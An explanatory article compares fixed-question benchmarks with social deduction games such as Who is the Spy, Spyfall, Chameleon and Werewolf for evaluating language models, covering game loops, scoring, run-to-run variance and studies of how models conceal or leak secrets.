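# Social deduction games as benchmarks for language models, compared with fixed question sets

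## Fixed question sets and social deduction games

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing large language models, are fixed question sets, also known as static benchmarks. Every model gets the same prompts, written in advance, and each prompt has an entry in an answer key. Since 2023, a smaller line of work has put models into social deduction games, in which some players have a secret role or secret information and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. Several models play in the same game, speaking in turn and voting, and the rules determine who wins.

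One entry in a fixed question set is an item. This one is invented, but many real items look like it:

> Nadia puts a parcel in the hall cupboard and goes out. While she is away, Omar moves the parcel to the garage. He does not tell her. Where will Nadia look for the parcel first?
> (A) the garage (B) the hall cupboard (C) Omar's car (D) the garden

In a fixed multiple-choice question set, the answer key lists the correct letter for each item, such as B. A script sends the prompt to the model, extracts the letter from the reply and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of items, so 430 matches on 500 items is 86 percent accuracy. Random guessing among four options would give about 25 percent.

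The parcel item tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend. Two published sets of this kind are ToMBench and FANToM. According to *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), both use multiple-choice questions about what the people in a story or conversation know and believe. MMLU-Pro and GPQA use the same format to test general knowledge and reasoning. Because the items stay the same whichever model answers them, anyone can rerun them and get much the same score, a laboratory can compare a new model with old ones without rerunning the old ones, and a reader who doubts a score can look up the questions the model got wrong.

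It is also why fixed question sets become less reliable over time. Contamination is the appearance of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers also end up. A model trained on the parcel item can produce "B" from recall, and its accuracy then overstates how well it reasons about Nadia's beliefs. A close copy has a similar effect, because changing the cupboard to a drawer and the parcel to a key leaves the pattern of the answer unchanged.

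A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Suppose two models score 97 and 98 percent on 500 items, a gap of five questions. If the items are a sample of all the questions the test's makers could have asked, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the sampling error on that gap is about one percentage point, as large as the gap itself. A better model could answer at most ten more questions correctly than the higher-scoring of the two.

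### The case for games

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, objected that existing tests rely on people to write and annotate questions, which is slow, costly and hard to scale or adapt to new purposes, and that the finished questions may still leak into training data. They also doubted that such tests capture much of intelligence, because a model can solve knowledge-heavy tasks like a "robot", in their word, without adapting what it says to the situation.

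The argument from ageing is plainest in Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Multicultural Spyfall*. When models compete against one another, the level needed to win rises as the models improve, so no fixed maximum exists for them to reach. Nor does the evaluation depend on a stored list of right answers that could leak. Extending the test to another language or culture takes a new list of places or foods, where a question set would need a new round of annotation. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, had made much the same case for Werewolf, and Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *WiS*, for Who is the Spy, which they consider less open to overfitting than a static dataset. (Overfitting here means getting better at one particular test without getting better at the ability behind it.)

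He, Zhou and Sap raise a different objection. They grant that theory-of-mind questionnaires give reproducible scores, but object that they cannot test behavior over many turns. In the parcel item, the model picks a letter and Nadia never replies. A player in a game has to act on its guess about what someone else believes, hear the reply, and stay consistent with what it said several turns earlier. Researchers had already tried open-ended conversation as a test, often with a second language model as judge, but such judges have known biases, including toward longer answers and text like their own. A game can be scored without a judge because its rules determine the winner.

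Critics of fixed question sets say that the questions leak into training data, that scores approach the maximum, and that the tests don't measure sustained interaction. The last criticism is hard to dispute for single multiple-choice questions. The claim that games will avoid the first two problems is so far based only on how games are designed, and the rules of social deduction games, along with plenty of advice on playing them, are also on the web.

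### The rules of four games

Each of the four games below sets a majority against a hidden minority. In a benchmark, a program deals out the secrets, passes on messages and counts votes. The rules vary somewhat between benchmarks, and some of the differences change which skills a player needs.

In Who is the Spy, or Undercover, every player gets a secret word and sees only their own. One player, the spy, gets a word similar to the one the others share, such as "lawn mower" when the others have "vacuum cleaner". Nobody tells the spy that it is the spy, so at the start no player knows which side they are on. In each round, every player gives a clue, a short public description of their word, without saying the word or repeating an earlier description. Then everyone votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The majority, called civilians or villagers, wins by voting out the spy.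 In Liang and colleagues' four-player version, the spy wins by being one of the last two players. In Hu and colleagues' six-player version, the spy wins once fewer than three civilians remain. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of the lawn mower example, uses two spies and four civilians and announces the side of each player who is eliminated.

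In Spyfall, a card game that Alexander Ushan designed and Hobby World published in 2014, every player except the spy gets a card showing the same location, such as a casino or a pirate ship. The spy's card shows only the role, so the spy has to work out the location. The players question one another about the place; a sample question on the publisher's page, Hobby World's *Spyfall*, is "When was the last time we got a payday?" A good answer convinces the others that the speaker knows the location without revealing it to the spy. The other players win if they agree to accuse the spy. The spy wins by escaping detection or by stopping the round and naming the location correctly, but loses if the guess is wrong.

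In person, Spyfall has a time limit, and any player may make an accusation at any time. Wibowo and colleagues limit the number of turns instead, because a clock would penalize slow models. In their version, every player sees the same list of 30 candidate places or foods, an accusation needs more than half the votes to succeed, and the spy wins if the turns run out. In the version that He, Li and colleagues use, the players vote someone out each round, and the spy wins by being one of the last two. The spy cannot win by guessing the location, although working it out still helps the spy to blend in.

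In The Chameleon, which Big Potato published in 2017, a face-up topic card shows a category and 16 words. Two dice and a code card point every player except one, the Chameleon, to the same secret word on the topic card. Each player, including the Chameleon, says only one word related to the secret. The example in Big Potato's *How to Play The Chameleon* has the topic Food and the secret word "chicken". A player who says "coop" almost gives the Chameleon the answer, while one who says "Sunday" may look like the Chameleon. Players may repeat each other's words, which the rules of Who is the Spy forbid. They then debate and vote on who the Chameleon is, and the dealer breaks ties. If they accuse the wrong person, the Chameleon wins. If they catch the Chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret word and wins if the guess is right; otherwise the other players win.

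Werewolf is the oldest of the four. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, created it as Mafia in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin added the werewolves in 1997. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. At night the werewolves secretly choose a player to kill, and some villagers use special powers. Bailis and colleagues use an eight-player game with two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor protects one player from attack. During the day the survivors debate and vote on whom to expel. They may lie, so a werewolf can claim to be the Seer. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players. He, Li and colleagues use six players and replace the Doctor with a Witch, who has one potion to save the night's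 victim and another to poison someone.

Two simple simulations by Bailis and colleagues show how much Werewolf depends on communication. With no exchange of information, the villagers won 1.2 percent of 100,000 simulated games. When the Seer announced every werewolf it found and everyone believed it, the villagers won every time. Actual play is harder than the second simulation because the villagers have to decide whether to believe the Seer, and a Seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target for the next night.

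The games also differ in who starts out knowing more. Werewolves know more than villagers, because they know who is on which side, and they have to lie about it. The spy in Spyfall and the chameleon in Chameleon lack the one fact that the other players share, and have to hide their ignorance. In Who is the Spy, both sides know equally little, and players have to work out whether their own word is the odd one before they can decide what to hide.

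None of the four has an answer key like the parcel item's. In the first round, a player with "vacuum cleaner" can safely say "You push it back and forth", because that also fits a lawn mower. But the same sentence breaks the rules if another player has just said it.

### Benchmarks since 2023

Two early benchmarks date from October 2023. SpyGame, by Liang and colleagues, uses Who is the Spy. AvalonBench uses Resistance: Avalon, a relative of Werewolf in which players vote on who goes on missions and hidden traitors can make a mission fail. Werewolf Arena, from Google Research, followed in July 2024. In December 2024, a group at Alibaba posted WiS, an online platform where people can enter their own models in games of Who is the Spy.

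The MindGames contest was part of the 2025 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its games were Colonel Blotto, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. Only Secret Mafia is a social deduction game. Multicultural Spyfall came out in January 2026. On February 2, Kelly announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf and poker were being added to Kaggle Game Arena, a public site that Google DeepMind and Kaggle had opened in 2025 with chess. The MindGames organizers' paper, *MINDGAMES*, appeared in May 2026.

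SocialGym followed in August 2026 with 22 games. Six of them have hidden roles, including all four described above. In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues used games from SocialGym to train models as well as test them.

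## How a benchmark runs one game

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a "player" in these benchmarks is a series of separate requests to the same model. Each request contains everything the player is allowed to know at that point. The model's reply is the player's next move, and an ordinary program runs the rest of the game.

### The loop in SpyGame

SpyGame has one of the simplest loops. For four players, the pseudocode in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* comes to this:

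1. The program takes a pair of similar words, picks one at random for the spy and gives the other word to the remaining three players.
2. It starts a history for each player, which at first holds only that player's word and the number of players.
3. It asks each player in turn for a clue, and adds the clue to the history before asking the next player.
4. It asks each player in turn for a vote, and adds the vote to the history too.
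5. The player with the most votes leaves. If that player was the spy, the majority side wins. Otherwise the program goes back to step 3 with one player fewer, unless only two are left, in which case the spy wins.

Liang and colleagues prompt separately for the reasoning before each clue and each vote, so each player has four actions. The player first guesses the other word from the clues so far. It then gives its own clue, which is vague if it believes it is the spy and more pointed if it believes it is not. Next, it reasons about everyone's word and side, including its own, and then it votes. Only the clues and votes go into the shared history.

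Here is an invented round with the words "umbrella" and "raincoat", in which Player 3 is the spy.

| Player | Secret word | Clue | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | umbrella | "You need it when the weather turns." | Player 3 |
| 2 | umbrella | "It keeps you dry on the way to work." | Player 1 |
| 3 | raincoat | "Most people keep one near the front door." | Player 1 |
| 4 | umbrella | "A strong wind can turn it inside out." | Player 1 |

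Player 3 speaks after two clues that both fit a raincoat, so it has no reason yet to think its word is the odd one. The fourth clue does not fit, because wind does not turn a raincoat inside out. By the vote, Player 3 can work out that it is probably the spy and that the others probably have "umbrella". The other players have less evidence, since the first three clues fit both words. Player 1 gave the vaguest clue and gets three votes.

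The program removes Player 1 and continues the game, so everyone can infer that Player 1 was not the spy. In the second round, Player 3 can describe an umbrella ("People leave them on trains") and has to survive one more vote.

The order of voting can matter because the pseudocode adds each vote to the history immediately. Player 4 sees three votes before casting its own and can join the majority. Collecting all the votes at the same time would prevent this.

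### What each player sees

In Who is the Spy, a player sees the public history and one secret word. Werewolf is harder to run because the werewolves confer at night and the Seer learns things that nobody else may know. He, Zhou and Sap handle this in SocialGym by making each message public, visible to one team, or private to one player. The program copies a message into a player's inbox only if that player may see it.

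The program then puts the contents of the inbox into a prompt that has the same layout in all 22 games. The prompt gives the player's name, the rules, the goal of the player's role, the player's secret, the messages so far, the currently available actions and the reply format. A separate file for each game lists the phases and specifies who may act in each one, in what order, and who sees the result. Werewolf has five phases, three of them at night, and the program repeats them until one side wins or the game reaches 40 turns.

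Werewolf Arena's program records events such as deaths and expulsions for each player. At the end of every round, the model also writes a summary of the debate, which it gets back in later rounds. A model that summarizes badly starts the next round with a poor record of what players said. Because benchmarks handle memory differently, the same model could do better in one than in another for reasons that have little to do with lying or spotting lies.

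### Turns instead of a clock

Wibowo and colleagues run Spyfall with five players and ten turns instead of a clock. In the first five turns, each player questions the next in a fixed order, so that everyone asks and answers at least once, and nobody may guess or accuse. In the last five, the questioner chooses whom to ask. After each answer, the spy may guess the place, and then the players may vote. Kim and colleagues also replace the clock with a set number of turns in their seven-player Spyfall variant, described in *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* (2024). They do this to make games reproducible, because with a clock the amount of talk would depend on how fast the models replied.

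Besides a turn limit, a benchmark needs a rule for who speaks next. Most use a fixed or shuffled order. In Werewolf Arena (Bailis et al.), players bid for the right to speak. Before each turn, every player picks a number from 0 (it would rather listen) to 4 (someone has addressed it directly and it must respond). The highest bidder speaks. The program breaks ties at random, with better odds for players whom the last speaker mentioned. A debate ends after eight turns.

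Bidding tests how well a model chooses when to speak, which a fixed order cannot do. It also lets some models speak more than others. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's werewolves spoke an average of 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's. Bailis and colleagues think speaking more gave Gemini's villagers more chances to catch GPT-4's werewolves. That is plausible, but ten games are too few to show it.

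### The loop as a formal model

*MINDGAMES*, by the organizers of the MindGames contest, describes the same loop in mathematical terms. The game's state is all the information the program holds about the game at a given moment. In Secret Mafia, this includes who has which role, who is still alive and whether it is day or night. No player sees the state. The program uses it to produce an observation for each player, a text containing only what that player may know. The mafia's private channel appears in its members' observations but not in the villagers'.

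An action is any text that a model can write, but it is admissible only if the rules accept it in the current state. A vote in Secret Mafia must be the number of a living player in square brackets. What happens after an inadmissible action depends on the game. One rule determines who must act in each state, and another determines the next state from the current state and the actions taken. Players get rewards only when the game reaches a final state, for example 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

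A multiple-choice item fits the same description, as a game with one player, one observation and one action, in which the reward depends on the answer key. In a longer game with a reward only at the end, a single number scores everything a player did. A clever clue in a lost game receives the same −1 as a foolish one. A villager whom the mafia kill on the first night receives the team's result without having spoken.

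Hu and colleagues soften this in WiS. If the players catch the spy in the first round, the spy gets nothing and the surviving civilians share 12 points. If they catch it in the second round, the spy gets 4 points and the surviving civilians share 8. A spy that wins gets all 12. Each correct vote also moves one point from the spy to the voter, so a civilian who identifies the spy gains a point even if the others vote differently.

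### Two kinds of average

The score on a fixed question set is an average over items. The score in a game is an average over several things at once:

> game score = average result over opponents, roles, seats and deals

A seat is a place in the speaking order, and a deal is one assignment of the secret words or roles. Two benchmarks with identical rules can measure different quantities if they schedule different opponents or if one gives a model the spy's role more often. He, Zhou and Sap found that GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37 percent when it also played the villagers. These win rates mean little unless the reader knows which models played the villagers.

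Games also take more model requests per result. The 4,588 games in SocialGym took 155,971 requests, or about 34 per game, while each item in a fixed set takes one request and gives one right or wrong answer. If a model answers 86 percent of 500 items correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A model that wins about half its games would need to play more than 1,000 of them for the same precision.

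Tests are also harder to repeat. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, the same prompt often produces different answers, and the small differences add up over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts at multi-step tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero.

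In a game with several players, one different reply changes what all the others read next. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports on a game in which six players make ten moves each. Replays could reproduce the seating and the random draws exactly, but not the models' text. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero only modestly reduced the average number of different games in ten plays of the same set-up, from 6.6 to 5.5. The paper concludes that a replay is a new sample of the same design.

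The result of a single social game can be very noisy. Survivor, a six-player game in SocialGym, has no hidden roles, but its players talk and vote one another out much as they do in social deduction games. When He, Zhou and Sap played the same deals twice with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed in 73 percent of the deals. If the winner were chosen at random, it would change in 83 percent.

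The averages are much steadier. Ranking the ten models on a random fifth of the SocialGym games gave almost the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. High agreement is easier to reach here because the fifth is part of the full set and the models range from GPT-5-mini down to one with 1.7 billion parameters. Ranking closely matched models would take many more games.

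One remedy is to set as much as possible in advance. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes clembench, a collection of dialogue games whose exact starting positions are public and versioned. According to the paper, the results are reproducible as long as providers leave their models unchanged, since small differences in wording should average out over many positions. In a social deduction game, the other players would also have to stay the same, and benchmarks differ most in how they choose those players.

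### A guest among fixed hosts

In SpyGame, the model under test is always the spy, and three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo fill the other seats. Liang and colleagues collected 50 word pairs and gave the spy each word in a pair once, so each model plays 100 games. The games are cheap to run, and every model faces the same opponents, but the benchmark doesn't test how well a model can find a spy.

In 2023, GPT-4 won 33 percent of its games, GPT-3.5-Turbo 21 percent, Text-Davinci-003 18 percent and Text-Davinci-002 16 percent. GPT-4 won 34 and 32 percent in two more runs with a different speaking order. Liang and colleagues attributed GPT-4's lead to a superior ability to deceive the hosts and avoid suspicion.

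They do not compare these figures with chance, which is easy to work out. Suppose that every player votes at random. In the first round, each of the four players is equally likely to leave, so the spy survives with probability 3/4. In the second round, three players are left and the spy survives with probability 2/3. The spy then wins with probability

> 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

All four models did worse than that. With 100 games, the standard error on GPT-4's result is about 5 percentage points, so the gap between 33 and 50 percent is unlikely to be bad luck. The hosts found the spy more often than they would have by chance, presumably because the spy's clues gave it away. GPT-4 hid better than the older models, but it still lost two-thirds of its games to GPT-3.5-Turbo players. Its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is somewhat uncertain, because a gap of 12 games in 100 is only about two standard errors.

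The average number of rounds each spy survived suggests when spies were caught. GPT-4's average was 2.18, but a four-player game has at most two votes, so the average can exceed 2 only if a win counts as a third round. If so, the hosts voted GPT-4 out in the first round in about 15 percent of games, less often than the 25 percent expected by chance, and in the second round in about 52 percent. The other three models show the same pattern, so spies seem to have been caught mostly after giving a second vague clue.

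Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with parts of the loop removed. Its win rate fell to 26 percent without the step in which it guesses the other word, and to 21 percent without the reasoning step. With 100 games, the first drop could be chance, and the second is borderline. If the drops are real, the prompts around a model can matter as much as the choice of model, since GPT-3.5-Turbo also won 21 percent of its games with the full loop.

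### A round-robin of teams

In SocialGym, He, Zhou and Sap had each of ten models play every other model, but not itself. Three of the models are from OpenAI, and the other seven are smaller models with open weights. In the six hidden-role games, one model fills all the seats on one side and its opponent fills all the seats on the other. Each pair plays six matches of each game, with the sides swapped for half of them, which makes 270 matches each of Werewolf, Spyfall and the other four games. The program shuffles the seats before each match.

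This design measures both sides and does not depend on one model's habits as host. Wibowo and colleagues use a similar one for Multicultural Spyfall, with six models and 600 games for each of the 15 pairs, or 9,000 in all. Adding models requires many more games, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Filling a whole team with one model also makes it clear which model won. But the villagers then only have to understand and trust copies of themselves, so the score does not measure how well a model would work with unfamiliar teammates.

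### An open ladder

MindGames let anyone enter. During the 2025 contest, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games, 6,214 of them Secret Mafia. An agent is a model plus the prompts, memory and code its makers built around it. These additions can make a large difference. In one team's own tests of Secret Mafia, GPT-5-mini won 15 percent of its games with minimal prompts and 70 percent when one part of the system assessed the situation and another chose the move. A high place on the ladder therefore reflects the whole system more than the model inside it.

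On a ladder, an agent plays whichever other agents are waiting in the queue. The first stage of MindGames ran this way from July to October 2025, and the organizers supplied some agents to keep the queue moving. Entrants found that they could raise their ratings by repeatedly playing the weak ones. For the final stage, the organizers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required each agent to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia. They also discarded any game in which a player ran out of time, so a slow agent's unfinished games did not count against it.

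WiS is also an open ladder, and the number of games matters even more there. An agent gives up one point to enter each game, and six equally good players who share 12 points get two each on average, so an average agent gains a point per game and can climb just by playing often. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that more games make a result more trustworthy, but the score still partly reflects how often an agent plays rather than its skill.

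After the contest, the MindGames organizers released a way to test new agents without a live ladder. It uses frozen copies of four of the best small agents from the Secret Mafia final and a fixed schedule of 96 games. Secret Mafia has six seats, so one of the four fills two seats in each game, and the new agent plays in every seat equally often. Every run of the schedule has the same seating, roles and order of games. The agents' words can still differ, and 96 games leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. In *MINDGAMES*, the organizers call the resulting rating a local estimate because it rests on games against only four opponents, and they think a stable ranking needs more than 15 agents.

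## Describing a secret without giving it away

In Chameleon, Spyfall and Who is the Spy, players describe a secret in front of a hidden opponent who does not have it. Allies listen for signs that the speaker knows the secret, while the opponent tries to work out what it is. A clue that reassures allies usually helps the opponent too, because both hear the same words.

### One card, 16 animals

Suppose four players have a Chameleon card with 16 animals. Eight lay eggs (penguin, ostrich, eagle, duck, crocodile, tortoise, cobra, frog) and eight do not (lion, elephant, horse, bat, whale, bear, rabbit, mouse). The secret word is "penguin", and the first player says "flightless". This clue fits only the penguin and the ostrich, so the Chameleon has a 1/2 chance of guessing the secret. If the player says "eggs" instead, the clue fits eight words and the Chameleon's chance falls to 1/8.

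The vaguer clue costs the speaker some trust. Before any clues, an ally suspects each of the other three players equally, with probability 1/3. A Chameleon who speaks first has to bluff, for example by picking an animal at random and describing that. If its clue fits two of the 16 animals, there is a 2/16 chance that the penguin is one of them. If its clue fits eight, the chance is 8/16. A player who knows the secret gives a fitting clue every time. Suppose that bluffers and honest players choose equally broad clues. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the ally's suspicion of a speaker whose clue fits the secret and *k* words in all:

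> suspicion = (1/3 × k/16) / (1/3 × k/16 + 2/3) = k / (k + 32)

| Clue | Words it fits | Chameleon's chance of guessing the secret | Chance that a bluff this broad fits | Ally's suspicion of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tuxedo" | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 3% |
| "flightless" | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 6% |
| "eggs" | 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 20% |
| "animal" | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 33% |

In every row, the Chameleon's chance of guessing the secret word multiplied by the chance of a lucky bluff is 1/16. A clue that cuts the chance of guessing to a quarter therefore makes a lucky bluff four times as likely.

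Vague clues can also narrow the list when combined. If three players in turn each give a clue that fits half of the remaining words, the candidates fall from 16 to eight, four and then two, and the Chameleon again has a 1/2 chance of guessing the word. A later speaker can avoid narrowing the list further by giving a clue that fits the same eight animals as "eggs", such as "hatchling", but a Chameleon who has heard "eggs" can give the same kind of clue.

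Real clues rarely split a card cleanly into words that fit and words that don't. "Waddle" points strongly to the penguin and weakly to the duck. The same reasoning applies when the probabilities are uneven. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses it to analyze Decrypto, a game in which one player sends hints to a partner while an eavesdropper listens. Both listeners update their beliefs about what the hint means, and the eavesdropper intercepts hints that are too literal.

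A model answering a fixed question set doesn't have to hide the answer from anyone. For the question "What is a penguin?", "a flightless black-and-white seabird" earns full marks, while "something that lays eggs" earns few or none. Adding correct detail never lowers the score, so a model can do very well without ever deciding how much to hold back.

### DEEP: describing a word in two ways

In *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Liang and colleagues introduced SpyGame and a simpler test, DEEP, which has no other players. In DEEP, the model describes 40 target words, some in Chinese and some in English, in two modes. In the "aggressive" mode, it has up to 100 words to describe the target precisely, so that someone can easily guess it. In the "conservative" mode, it first thinks of similar words, then describes what they have in common in at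 most ten words, so that others cannot guess the target.

GPT-4 rates from 1 to 5 how accurately each description matches the target and some distractor words chosen in advance. Liang and colleagues want a precise description to score high on the target and low on the distractors, and a guarded one to do the reverse.

The precise mode was close to saturated from the start. All four OpenAI models scored 5.00 on the target words, and the four open models scored between 4.08 and 4.78. The guarded mode separated the models more:

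| Model | Target, GPT-4 judge (lower is better) | Distractors, GPT-4 judge (higher is better) | Target, human raters | Distractors, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | 3.27 | 1.44 | – | – |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 3.68 | 2.50 | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.81 | 2.35 | 3.83 | 2.15 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 3.89 | 2.07 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.89 | 2.15 | – | – |
| Text-Davinci-002 | 4.27 | 2.49 | – | – |
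| GPT-4 | 4.38 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.76 | 2.68 | 3.46 | 2.44 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did best in both modes, but the judge's scores only partly support this in the guarded mode. GPT-4 has the highest distractor score, but six of the other seven models have a better target score, including Baichuan-7B, one of the weakest models in the test. The gap between the two scores, which should be small for a good disguise, is also smaller for Text-Davinci-003 (1.18) than for GPT-4 (1.32).

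The human ratings support the claim much better, though they cover only three models. The raters thought GPT-4's guarded descriptions matched the targets and the distractors almost equally well. There were only two raters, and they gave GPT-4 very different target scores, 2.08 and 3.62, but both ranked GPT-4 best and Vicuna-7B worst. On the same score, the GPT-4 judge ranks Vicuna-7B first. Liang and colleagues take the human ratings as confirmation that the automatic scores are sound, which is hard to reconcile with these conflicting rankings.

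Part of the trouble is that the judge rates how accurately a description fits the word, which is a poor measure of how much it reveals. "Lays eggs" is an accurate description of a penguin, so a rating of 5 would be fair even though the clue gives little away. A wrong or garbled description gets a low target score, so it looks like a clever disguise. That may be why Baichuan-7B came first, since its guarded descriptions didn't match the distractors either. A more direct test would be to have a reader guess the word from the description.

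### Scoring a clue with two readers

Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, do this with single clues in the style of Chameleon. The model sees a category, 10 to 12 candidate words and the secret, and writes a clue of one to five words. Other language models then play two readers. One reader does not know the secret and estimates how likely each candidate is. Its probability for the secret gives the leakage. The other reader knows the secret and sees the clue among five decoys, which Avsian and Heck generated without using the secret. Its probability that the real clue came from someone who knows the secret gives the utility. Both numbers are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is certainty, and the clue's score is

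> score = utility × (1 − leakage)

On the animal card, "flightless" gives the uninformed reader a 1/2 chance of guessing the secret, which is a leakage of 0.47 after rescaling. If the informed reader is certain that the clue is genuine, the score is 0.53. "Eggs" has a leakage of only 0.07, but if one of the decoys fits a penguin equally well, the informed reader splits its probability between the clue and that decoy, which lowers the utility to 0.40 and the score to 0.37. A vague clue scores well only if the informed reader can still distinguish it from what an uninformed player might say.

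The averages below cover 1,394 items for the models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is calculated for each clue and then averaged, so it does not equal the product of the other two averages.

| Source of the clue | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| A synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
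| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

Naming the category in other words outperformed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the newest models when the paper came out in March 2026. Gemini's very low utility is strange for such a capable model. Its replies may have been in the wrong format, or its clues may have been too obscure for the readers, which were older and weaker models.

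People's lead over models is probably smaller than it looks. The models were told to hint strongly at the secret, distinguish it from the other candidates and avoid clues that fit many of them. "Eggs" would break those instructions. People were asked for a word that showed knowledge of the secret without revealing it too directly, which is closer to how clues were scored. Avsian and Heck also collected three human clues for each of 117 items and counted only the best one, while each model had one attempt.

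When Gemma-3-27B wrote a clue and then a second clue based on the first, its leakage fell from 59 to 26 and its score rose to 40.8. The same procedure barely helped GPT-5.4.

SNEAK is a fixed set of prompts that anyone can rerun on a new model, but it has no answer key. Researchers can therefore test the trade-off between describing a secret and concealing it without running a full game, as long as the scoring counts what an opponent could learn from the answer. Asking for a single clue does not test whether a player can adjust to earlier clues or keep the secret once the others start asking questions.

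### Losing after catching the Chameleon

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play whole games of Chameleon and worked out how well the majority side could do in theory. Their version has four players, no discussion, and simultaneous voting.

A useful comparison is a majority that ignores the secret, says nothing informative and votes at random. It catches the Chameleon a quarter of the time, and the Chameleon then guesses wrong 15 times out of 16:

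> 1/4 × 15/16 = 23 percent

Karabag and colleagues prove that players who choose clues without regard to earlier ones do badly at both extremes. Suppose the players' clues for any two secrets are so similar that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most α. With N players and K words, a well-prepared Chameleon can then hold the majority's chance of winning to

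> 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K)

When α is close to zero, the majority's chance of winning is barely more than 1/N, because nobody can tell the Chameleon from the other players. If different secrets lead to clearly different clues, the majority's chance shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, because each clue gives the Chameleon more evidence about the secret.

Players who take earlier clues into account can do better. With 15 words, for example, the players can agree on a code in which each clue stands for a set of words. The first player names 12 words that include the secret, and each later player drops three more. The Chameleon also has to drop three, and may drop the secret by accident. If it does, the others notice, reveal nothing more and vote for it, and it has to guess among the three words it dropped. If nobody drops the secret, they vote for the first player.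 This strategy wins at least 33 percent of games whatever the Chameleon does. Models in a benchmark can't agree on a code, so 23 percent is the fairer comparison.

None of the models reached it. In these results, one model filled all four seats, and each model played 100 games:

| Model | Chameleon caught | Caught Chameleon guessed the secret | Majority won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
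| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

All six models caught the Chameleon more often than chance, but then lost because their clues had given the secret away. GPT-5 caught it in 64 games and lost every one. This is partly because its opponent was also GPT-5, which is good at guessing the secret as the Chameleon. Qwen3 32B won 11 percent of the time when it also played the Chameleon, but 2 percent when GPT-5 did.

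In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the Chameleon could guess the secret about 85 percent of the time from the first informed player's clue alone, and about 95 percent of the time from all the clues together. Later speakers gave less away, but the first clue was usually already enough to guess the secret.

Karabag and colleagues then told Llama 3.1 70B to be as cryptic as possible. Caught Chameleons guessed the secret in 68 percent of cases instead of 86, but the majority caught the Chameleon in only 22 percent of games instead of 44. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the majority's win rate rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations pushed it further toward concealment, which lowered the rate of correct guesses to 48 percent and raised the win rate to 11 percent. With the same method, Qwen3 32B reached a win rate of 18 percent, still lower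 than the rate for saying nothing at all.

### Giving the word away in discussion

SocialGym's version of Chameleon has five players and keeps the discussion, in which each player speaks once between the clues and the vote. He et al. checked the transcripts and found that five of their ten models sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. In one game where the secret word was "sleet", all four of its Citizens (the majority side) gave "sleet" as a clue.

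GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did this, but their Citizens named the word in the discussion in 70 and 96 percent of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then explained that all four pointed to rugby. Players are asked to justify their suspicions in the discussion, and the obvious way to defend a clue is to show how it fits the secret. The count is fairly reliable. In a manual check of 40 such games, a player stated or confirmed the word in 36, and in the other four the word came up only as one possibility.

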